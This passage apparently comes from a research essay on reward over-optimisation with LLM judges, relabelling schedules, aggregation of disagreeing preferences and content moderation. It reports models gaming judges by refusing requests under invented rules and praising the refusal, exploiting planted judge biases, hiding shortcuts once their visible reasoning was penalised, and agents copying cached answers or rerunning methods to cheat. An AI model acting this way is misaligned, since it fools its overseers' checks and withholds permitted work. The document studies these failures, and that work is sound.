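Even the stronger judge did not make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The rubrics help explain this, since 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. If people had relabelled every criterion, they might have found little wrong.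 They would have had to compare whole answers without the rubric to notice the decline.

Over-optimisation does not always happen. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 8.7%. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, but they were human, whereas a panel of models judged Mahmoud and colleagues' answers.

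In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see when a model would start exploiting them. Their reward added half a point whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the favoured feature had often appeared in good answers early in training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

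A stronger model used as a second judge can miss such problems, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges on about 164,000 examples labelled by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used those judges to train other models. When the judges gave a score directly, the result was ordinary over-optimisation, in which the judges' scores rose and the larger model's fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the larger model's scores rose as well, because the trained models had found a trick that worked on both. These models refused the request, invented a usage rule that it supposedly broke, and added an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, one such model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A person who read a few of its highest-scoring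 answers would have noticed the trick.

Developers can also hide a problem by penalising its visible signs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

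One defence is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the criteria the model optimises keep changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes this technique, called Rubric Dropout, and also proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Dropping criteria may make any one of them harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing criterion, such as a penalty for padding.

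### Automated research and tasks that people judge poorly

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents optimised against fixed measures for days. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of smaller models. The researchers chose ten kinds of behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery of the user. For each one, five agents proposed and tried training methods and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them.

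The best methods improved the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that optimised against a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised. The combined score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved got no credit for improving the others. When the researchers made the agents look for more novel methods against flattery, the winning method did at least as well on the optimised benchmarks but worse in a separate conversational audit, so some gaps between the measures and the goal remained.

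The longer version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods involved cheating. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. The paper also describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 65% on the conversational audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence than the main results because the audit was also the score being optimised.

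Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of an argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper considers tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding how much evidence a set of experiments provides about whether a future model is safe. It argues that if developers train agents on human approval for such tasks, the agents will make fewer of the mistakes that people notice and keep making the ones that people miss.

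Suppose 1,000 research summaries contain 50 arithmetic errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle misreadings, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes every error they catch, 5 arithmetic errors and 45 misreadings remain. Training has halved the errors, but reviewers would catch only 18% of those left, down from 50% before. More human labels wouldn't correct this, because reviewers would approve the same misreadings again.

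People make such mistakes too, and science usually corrects them through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the correction may come too late when the mistake is to deploy a dangerous model. They also expect AI agents' errors to be harder to spot, because the agents make unfamiliar mistakes and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. They offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and nobody knows how common such tasks are. Their argument does imply that relabelling works only when people can recognise a bad output. People can usually recognise a bad citation if they have the source and enough time.

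### Standards that change while people label

Raters' standards can change even if the model stays the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. The paper introduces a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs, and reports that users needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria partly by grading. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

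For example, someone rating replies about rent control may start by comparing how much space each side gets. After forty replies, the rater notices that some support one side with research and the other with only an anecdote, and begins to mark those as unfair. The first forty labels and the next forty follow different standards, so a judge tuned on all eighty will fit neither well, and an agreement rate won't show why.

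Later experiments with models in place of people also suggest that good criteria depend on seeing outputs. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for training a model, then tested how often the trained model beat a stronger one. The trained model won 31.3% of comparisons when the rubrics were written from the prompts alone, and 39.7% when GPT-4.1 had refined them by comparing several pairs of excellent and varied answers. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so the results don't show that people's standards would change in the same way.

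Drift is not always a mistake. The rater in the example has noticed something that matters, and the developer may want to add it to the guideline. If so, people should relabel the first forty replies. It also helps to have raters practise on varied outputs before their labels count, and to show each rater the items in a different random order so that drift doesn't affect the same items for every rater.

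### What a judge can take from rewritten rules

Sometimes the change in criteria is deliberate. A platform may add an exception to its content rules after a disputed case, or a developer may decide that a fair reply must correct false statements by either side. Some existing labels are then wrong under the new rules, even though the raters applied the old rules correctly.

A judge that reads the rules can apply some rule changes without retraining. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two open-weight models trained to label content by whatever written rules a developer supplies. Such a model can apply a new list of banned terms or a different word limit as soon as the developer edits the rules. This helps platforms that revise their rules often. A later section covers Meta's move to language models for moderation.

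The judge can only use what is in the text. If the new rule forbids "loaded language" and experienced moderators know from past cases which phrases count, the judge has to guess. Examples in the rules help, but somebody has to label them first. Judges can also misapply clearly worded rules. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 criteria that their judges had wrongly counted as met. The most common mistake, at 33%, was accepting an answer that satisfied only one part of a multi-part requirement. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Given a revised rule such as "gives both sides' main argument and corrects any false claim", a judge could easily accept an answer that satisfies only one part.

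The developer can use the judge to choose which labels to recheck. Suppose the judge scores 400 labelled replies under both the old rule and the new one, and its verdict changes on 60. People relabel those 60, plus 100 picked at random from the other 340. If none of the 100 labels changes, probably no more than about 3% of the unchecked ones are out of date. This takes 160 labels instead of 400. The random sample is essential because a judge that failed to apply half of the new rule would give the same verdict as before on many replies that now break it.

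### A relabelling schedule

For a run of reinforcement learning, a developer might proceed like this:

1. Before training, people label 200 random outputs, and the developer records how often the judge agrees with them. A random 100 of these outputs become the repeat set.
2. At each check during training, people label 200 new random outputs from the current model, without seeing the judge's scores.
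3. They also label the highest-scoring answer to each of 20 to 50 prompts, and compare some of these answers with the original model's without using the rubric.
4. The same raters label the repeat set again, without seeing their earlier labels.
5. If the judge has become less accurate, the developer pauses training, returns to an earlier version of the model, and retunes the judge on some of the new labels.

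Labelling the highest-scoring answers is the quickest way to find a new exploit. For the 2% flaw, each label on the highest-scoring of 64 answers has a 73% chance of revealing it, and five such labels are as likely to find it as 320 (5 × 64) random ones. But these labels don't provide an estimate of the judge's overall accuracy or show which good answers it rejects, which is what the random sample is for.

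The developer can use the repeat set to tell a change in the raters from a change in the model. Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters repeated their earlier labels about 93% of the time, so they changed about 7 in 100. At that rate, 13 or more changes in 100 labels would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A rater may slip on either occasion, so slips should produce about as many changes from "fair" to "unfair" as from "unfair" to "fair". If 12 of 13 changes go from "fair" to "unfair", the raters have almost certainly become stricter. The developer should then settle the new standard and relabel the older items before concluding that the judge is at fault.

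If the repeat set is stable but agreement on new outputs falls, the cause is probably the training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, people must label about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

outputs in each period. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 labels. A fall to 85% takes about 680 in each period, and with only 50 the developer could reliably detect nothing smaller than a fall to about 68%. A budget of 400 random labels therefore pays for the measurement before training and one check during it. If agreement has been stable for several periods, the developer can pool them. With 800 earlier labels to compare against, a new check needs about 140.

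Frequent checks also produce false alarms. In ten checks at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, so the developer should confirm any alarm with a second labelled batch before making changes. When people find the same obvious exploit in several top-scoring answers, the developer doesn't need to wait for a statistical test.

When to check the reward should depend on how far the model has changed. Exploitation began within 50 steps in most of Wang's runs but as late as step 478 in one run by Wang and colleagues, so no fixed interval suits every run. The developer can collect labels whenever the average reward has risen by a set amount, or when answers become much longer or start to share a phrase. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the reward kept rising almost to the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked, so a falling reward is not a useful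 trigger.

They also propose a warning sign that needs neither people nor a second judge. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program measures how much less probable the same answers would be without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The gap can't show what the rubric is missing, so people still have to read the answers.

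Nobody should tune the judge on the repeat set, and agents in training should not have access to it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that agents with file access found cached results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers.

Replacing bad labels can make a large difference. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) trained two copies of one model, the first on a benchmark's original labels and the second on recomputed labels. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% on 50 cases that physicians had labelled, and the second averaged 51.9%. With only 50 cases, the size of the gap is uncertain.

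It is less clear how often building a new reward from fresh labels is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues derive from their formula for reinforcement learning that splitting a run into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, raises the final true score by an amount proportional to log k. Going from one reward model to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They assume that every new reward model withstands optimization as well as the first, and they did not test the prediction.

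## Rewards for criteria on which people disagree

Suppose the pilot has shown that people still disagree about which replies on rent control are fair after rereading their labels and applying a better guideline. The developer serves a town where 60% of people lean left and 40% lean right. Suppose also that the developer knows exactly what share of each side finds each of three replies fair. One reply opens with the tenants' case, one gives both sides equal space, and one opens with economists' findings.

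| Reply | Left | Right | Whole town | Both sides counted equally | Less satisfied side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants first | 95% | 30% | 69% | 62.5% | 30% |
| Equal space | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Economists first | 50% | 90% | 66% | 70% | 50% |

Each of the last three columns has a different winner. More labels per reply would make these percentages more precise, and a better judge would predict them more accurately, but the developer would still have to decide which column to use as the reward.

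### Choosing the people

For a criterion like this, enough people are harder to get than enough labels. A simple random sample of 400 people, each giving one label, estimates the share who hold a view to within about 5 percentage points. If a tenth of them belong to a minority group, the developer has only 40 people from that group and can estimate the share within it to within about 15 points. Recruiting 100 people from each of four groups reduces the margin to about 10 points per group, and the developer can then weight the groups by population size to estimate the overall share.

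It is cheaper to collect 400 labels from 20 people, but they are much weaker evidence about the town. If each person gives m labels, and two labels by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 labels are worth about 60, and the margin of error is 13 points.

A larger sample doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong mix of people. If a panel for this town were 40% left and 60% right, it would put support for the tenants-first reply at 56% instead of 69%, however many people joined it.

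The best-known attempt to recruit widely is PRISM, from which Galatolo and Beloucif took their African age group. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples of at least 300 each from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. Participants described their values in a survey, then talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, some deliberately controversial. They rated the answers with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

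Participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the task and were paid £9 an hour. That comes to about £16,000 in total, or 23 pence for each of the 68,371 ratings, before recruitment fees and the researchers' time. A developer who can afford a vendor contract for preference labels can therefore afford a fairly broad sample of people. Representing everyone is harder. The participants all spoke English and came from one online platform, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

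### What ordinary preference training does with disagreement

A developer who simply trains a reward model on everybody's preference pairs has also chosen a voting rule, probably without knowing it. The usual model gives each reply a score and assumes that a person prefers reply a to reply b with probability

σ(score of a − score of b)

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities best fit the labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the labels also depend on something the model isn't given, such as the rater's politics, the model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any reply any score.

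For example, suppose there are three left-leaning and two right-leaning raters, and we replace the equal-space reply with a copy of the economists-first reply without its last paragraph. The left-leaning raters rank the tenants-first reply first, the economists-first reply second and the damaged copy last. The right-leaning raters rank the economists-first reply first, the damaged copy second and the tenants-first reply last. The table shows how many raters prefer the reply in each row to the reply in each column.

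| | Tenants first | Economists first | Damaged copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants first | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Economists first | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Damaged copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the tenants-first reply to each of the others, but the economists-first reply has the higher average win rate and gets the higher reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer the economists-first reply to the tenants-first reply, when only 40% do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation that explains why. The best-fitting model matches each reply's real average win rate, but its predictions for individual pairs can be far off.

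The damaged copy changes which reply wins, although nobody ranks it first. Without it, the tenants-first reply would win 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often produce many near-copies of the same answer. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the three left-leaning raters falsely ranked the damaged copy above the economists-first reply, the economists-first reply's average would fall to 40% and their favourite would win.

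Borda count can reasonably be defended because it favours replies that most people can accept over replies that one group loves and another detests. Critics say this also rewards blandness. But many developers don't use Borda count consistently. According to Halpern and colleagues, they often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which leads to a different rule, Copeland's. That rule counts how many other replies each reply beats by majority vote, so the tenants-first reply would win. This step looks like data cleaning, but it can reverse the reward produced from the same five raters.

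The Borda result also has exceptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that training does follow pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But when the population is closely divided on a pair, one label is a poor guide to the majority's preference. Simple reward models can do worse than Borda. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that when the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features, as in a linear probe, standard fitting can rank one reply above another that every voter prefers.

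Pairwise votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information annoys 80% of students, leaving each one point worse off, and helps the other 20%, leaving each 20 points better off. The average benefit is +3.2 points, but students would vote 80 to 20 against including it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone if it doesn't know who made them. Ratings on a scale, as in PRISM, record intensity, but two people who feel the same way may give different scores.

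A developer can at least choose the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) provides training losses that follow Copeland's rule or Kemeny's rule, the latter of which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes.

### Predicting a jury's votes

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide explicitly whose votes count. It trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment, based on the comment's text and what the model has learned about the rater and the rater's groups. The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts every juror's vote and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often other juries would have disagreed. It can also find the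 smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict.

The raters had scored comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary model's predictions were off by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. A version given raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling raters individually. The ordinary model was especially inaccurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which the jury model reduced to 0.65. When 16 online moderators composed juries, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-white raters in the dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the verdicts.

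The method needs far more than a few hundred labels. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments with five labels each, from 17,280 people who had each labelled at least 20 comments. At a dollar a label, that would cost more than $500,000. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a cheaper design that learns a small number of shared reward functions and represents each person as a weighted mix of them. With five functions, adding a person means estimating five weights. An explicit voting rule then combines the personal rewards.

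Coyne gives jury learning as an example of raters having authority over the system. That seems generous, because the model casts the jurors' votes on comments they never saw, and whoever allocates the seats can choose the result. In the rent control example, a jury drawn in proportion to the town favours the tenants-first reply, while one with equal seats for each side favours the economists-first reply. The real benefit is that other people can see how the seats were allocated and object.

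### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

A reward model can also predict how much people's opinions of a reply vary. In the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, each reply has a mean μ and a spread s, and people prefer a to b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The developer can then rank replies by a low percentile instead of the mean. A reply with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 has a first percentile of −2.7, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5 has a first percentile of 0.3. The second reply wins because fewer people strongly dislike it.

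They tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The model was not told which criterion applied to each pair. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
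| Mean and spread, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for fixed score levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities for fixed score levels, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting the spread of scores helped only when the ranking used it. The spread was also a sign that something was missing from the data, as the mean scores explained 53% of the variation in the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The hidden difference here was between two sets of instructions, and caution was the right response to it. But on political questions, ranking by a low percentile would penalise any reply that one side strongly dislikes, including an accurate one.

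Preference pairs can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two more yes/no labels per reply solve this. One records whether the reply exceeds a low standard of quality, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. The paper calls these labels anchors, though they differ from the anchor sets described earlier. If the low standard is 0 and the high one is 1, a reply that 90% of people place above the low standard and 30% place above the high one has a mean of 0.7 and a spread of 0.55. If the figures for another reply are 70% and 50%, its mean is 1.0 and its spread 1.9, so it is better on average but much more divisive.

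People could answer both questions, but in these experiments the anchors came only from models. A Skywork reward model and two DeepSeek judges scored each reply, and Fang and colleagues set the standards at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. A single score from a judge doesn't show how much people's opinions of a reply vary. Only the preference pairs could show this, and in one of the four datasets even those votes came from reward models.

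The anchors may have helped mainly by passing on a stronger model's judgement. Skywork anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one of the datasets from 72.6% to 82.9%, but the Skywork model scored 93.1% by itself. On the human votes in PPE Preference, they raised accuracy only from 60.4% to 61.3%. The proof is useful to a developer who plans to ask people both questions, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

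### Protecting the worst-off group, or giving each group its own reward

Some methods optimise for the least satisfied group. MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, learns separate rewards for different groups and trains the model to raise the lowest one. Coyne describes a related method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritises the groups with the largest accumulated training error. In the town, this approach would choose the equal-space reply, which gets 60% support on both the left and the right, over the tenants-first reply, which gets 95% on the left and 30% on the right.

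Small samples make this approach unreliable. Suppose ten groups all have a true approval rate of 60%, and the developer asks 40 people from each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 48%, so the developer would be optimising for a group whose low rate was due to chance. The developer also has to decide which groups count. Dividing the town by age, or into renters and owners, could identify a different worst-off group.

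If each group has its own reward, no group has to compromise. Left-leaning users would get the tenants-first reply and right-leaning users the economists-first one. This approach suits forums that already set their own rules, but dividing 400 labels among four communities leaves 100 each, and a minority within a community can still lose every vote. Separate rewards are a poor fit for political fairness, because an assistant that tells each side what that side considers fair may never show people the case they least want to hear.

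### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to attach corrections and context to posts, looks for notes that people with different views rate as helpful. Its basic formula is

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If people on one side like a note and people on the other don't, the slant term accounts for the difference. X shows a note as helpful only if its score passes a threshold, and most proposed notes never do.

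Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first is helpful to 95% of the left and 25% of the right, and so to 81% of all raters. The second is helpful to 75% of each side. A simple average ranks the first note higher. With the two sides' viewpoints set at +1 and −1, the formula estimates the chance that someone in the middle would find each note helpful, which is about 60% for the first and 75% for the second.

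This corrects for having too many raters from one side, but it doesn't require both sides to approve. A note that pleases everyone on the left and half the right would also score 75%. A developer who wants both sides to approve can require a majority on each. With 50 raters per side, at least 32 on each side must approve before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (an evenly divided side would give 32 or more approvals about 3% of the time). That takes 100 labels per reply, so 400 labels would test only four replies. A reward based on cross-group agreement therefore needs a model to predict agreement on other replies, and a large set of labels from known people to train that model.

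Requiring agreement can also suppress true statements. If one side rejects a well-supported finding about rents, a reply that reports the finding may fail. Citation accuracy should therefore stay a separate criterion that neither side can veto.

### Public input into written principles

People can also vote on the rules instead of the replies. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a group chosen to be representative writes the principles and a language model applies them. In an early trial by Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them.

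Voting on principles makes good use of a small number of people. If 400 randomly chosen people each vote on 20 principles, the developer knows the support for each principle to within about 5 percentage points, and a judge can apply the winning principles to millions of replies. The weakness is that people may agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, nearly everyone in the town might vote for "treat both sides fairly" but disagree about what counts as fair.

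PRISM provides some evidence of this gap. In its survey, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a chatbot, and they later rated the same qualities as reasons for preferring particular answers. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, though Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design may be partly responsible. The survey also shows which principles would be easy to agree on. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100 for importance, with little variation. The importance of a model reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and opinions ranged widely.

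A developer should therefore ask some of the people who voted for the principles to label replies as well. If most left-leaning voters think the judge applies "treat both sides fairly" correctly and most right-leaning voters think it does not, the two groups agreed on the wording of the principle but still disagree about how to apply it.

### When several answers are acceptable

Some apparent disagreement comes from asking people to pick one best answer when several are valid. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question of when Malaysia became independent. One good answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The paper calls reducing several valid answers to one target "preference-validity compression".

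In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of the people who saw it accepted.

That figure alone doesn't show that the answers reflected different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about office norms. Two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business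 practice, because it explained what was at stake.

On 44 of the 107 prompts, the top answers were tied, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke ties. A developer can avoid this by judging whether each answer is acceptable and giving every acceptable answer the same score. Training that subtracts the average score then doesn't favor one acceptable answer over another.

### The case for a declared standard

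All these methods still require the developer to make choices about seats, groups or voting rules. A developer might reasonably skip the methods, write a definition of fairness and announce that the model will follow it. For instance, the definition might count a reply as fair if it gives each side's main argument in terms that side's supporters would accept, and corrects false statements by either side.

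This makes the task feasible again with a few hundred labels. Raters now judge what the definition requires rather than what they consider fair, and a detailed guideline can bring them close to agreement, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Kappa becomes a sensible measure again, and the developer can tune a judge on 200 labels and test it on 200 others. To check that the definition is clear, the developer can have people from both sides apply it, whether or not they like it. If each side reads it differently, it is not yet clear enough for anyone to hold the company to it.

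Preserving every view can also do harm. Suppose 30% of raters see nothing wrong with a slur against a minority. Soft labels, or a jury chosen in proportion to the population, would give that opinion 30% of the weight. If those raters formed their own group, a method that protects the least satisfied group might even let them block a rule against the slur. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A platform that has decided to ban slurs has no reason to build this disagreement into its reward.

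Coyne also argues that a company remains fully responsible for the result when raters only extend its own judgement, but can partly blame them if it treats them as experts or representatives. He warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises public input but keeps control of the outcome. An openly declared standard avoids this, though he also sees a danger that a few designers will impose their views on everyone else. He would let companies decide on matters such as tone, but recommends binding public input on political controversies.

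Whether a declared standard is acceptable depends on who it affects. Disclosure may be enough for customers who can easily switch to another product. The company should publish the definition, a set of borderline cases with their labels, who wrote them, and how each political side judges the results. If 95% of people on the left and 30% on the right consider a typical reply fair, customers can take that into account.

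People can consent to an assistant's standard only if they have an alternative. Someone who chooses between two assistants with different published standards has consented to the standard of the one they chose, but a pupil or benefits claimant who must use the assistant a public office provides has not. The body that chose the assistant must then take responsibility for its standard, as it would for any other rule it imposed.

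Other people are affected without being users, such as someone whose post a classifier removes or a candidate whom an assistant describes to voters. They need to be able to appeal to somebody who can reverse the decision and, if the same complaint keeps coming up, change the standard. (The next section covers how often appeals succeed.) I would be reluctant to rely on disclosure and appeals alone for an assistant that a large part of the electorate consults, because voters who never notice a slant can't appeal against it. Coyne's case for binding public input is strongest for this kind of assistant.

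### Rewarding only the agreed part

A developer who has neither a defensible standard nor the money for a representative panel can still train on the criteria both sides accept. In the rent control example, large majorities on each side might agree that a reply should cite its sources and include each side's main argument, but the two sides might disagree about whether they should get equal space. The reward would then score the sources and the arguments but not the division of space. Replies that differ only in how they divide the space would get the same score, so training would not favour one over another.

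Leaving a question out of the reward doesn't make the model neutral on it, because the model keeps its existing tendencies and training on the other criteria may change them by accident. For example, if replies grow longer because they now include every main argument, most of the extra words may go to one side. To check for such a shift, a program can count the words given to each side in a few hundred replies before and after training, and people from both sides can compare a sample.

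The remaining cases are too numerous for people to decide one by one during training. If 5% of the 5.3 million scores in a run like R1-Zero's involved a contested question, people would have to make 265,000 decisions. They can instead vote on questions that each cover a recurring kind of case. With 20 questions and 50 people from each side, this takes 2,000 votes. If at least 32 of the 50 people on each side give the same answer to a question, that answer becomes a rule that the judge applies. The other questions stay out of the reward. Once the model is in use, people can also review individual cases in which a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

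Someone first has to identify the contested cases, and models are poor at this, as the experiments on Arabic comments showed. The developer should therefore also show both sides a random sample of the replies that the system treats as uncontroversial.

Some questions also have no neutral option. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Declining is a position too, and many people would object to it. A reward that ignores the question leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so somebody has to choose which answer to reward, either by a vote or by a standard they are prepared to defend.

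## What content moderation systems in use show

Social media platforms write rules on what people may post, then apply them to far more material than their staff could read. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million decisions to restrict posts or accounts that eight large platforms reported to a public European Union database between July and December 2025. That is about 40 a second, while R1-Zero's entire training run used 5.3 million scores.

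In the first half of 2025, 99% of content moderation decisions in the EU enforced platforms' own terms and conditions rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Software makes many of these decisions, so moderation is the largest test so far of automated judgement against written rules. As with a reward, there is pressure to exploit its errors. Scammers keep changing their posts until some get through, much as a model in training finds outputs that its judge wrongly accepts. But the author of a removed post can complain, which provides evidence about mistakes that a training run doesn't produce.

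### Labelled samples, appeals and outside review

Platforms can estimate their own error rate by having people label a sample. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company does this for Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers recheck a sample of the content Meta has acted against, and precision is the share that broke the rules. Two people may label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree. Precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Estimating a precision of 91% to within one percentage point takes about 3,100 labels, which a company of Meta's size can easily collect.

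The same mistakes can look common or rare depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is compatible with a precision of 91%. If a platform removes 0.5% of posts and 9% of those removals are wrong, it mistakenly removes 0.045% of all posts. The 9% is the relevant figure for judging the system's removal decisions.

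Precision doesn't measure the violations that a platform misses. To estimate those, Meta labels a general sample of content and calculates prevalence, or how common violations are. The estimate depends on how reviewers label the sample. Measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Better training had also raised the figure for violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

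In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools in measuring prevalence. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but the new way of measuring may account for some of it. If similar models both moderate posts and label the sample, they may miss the same violations, which the estimate would then leave out.

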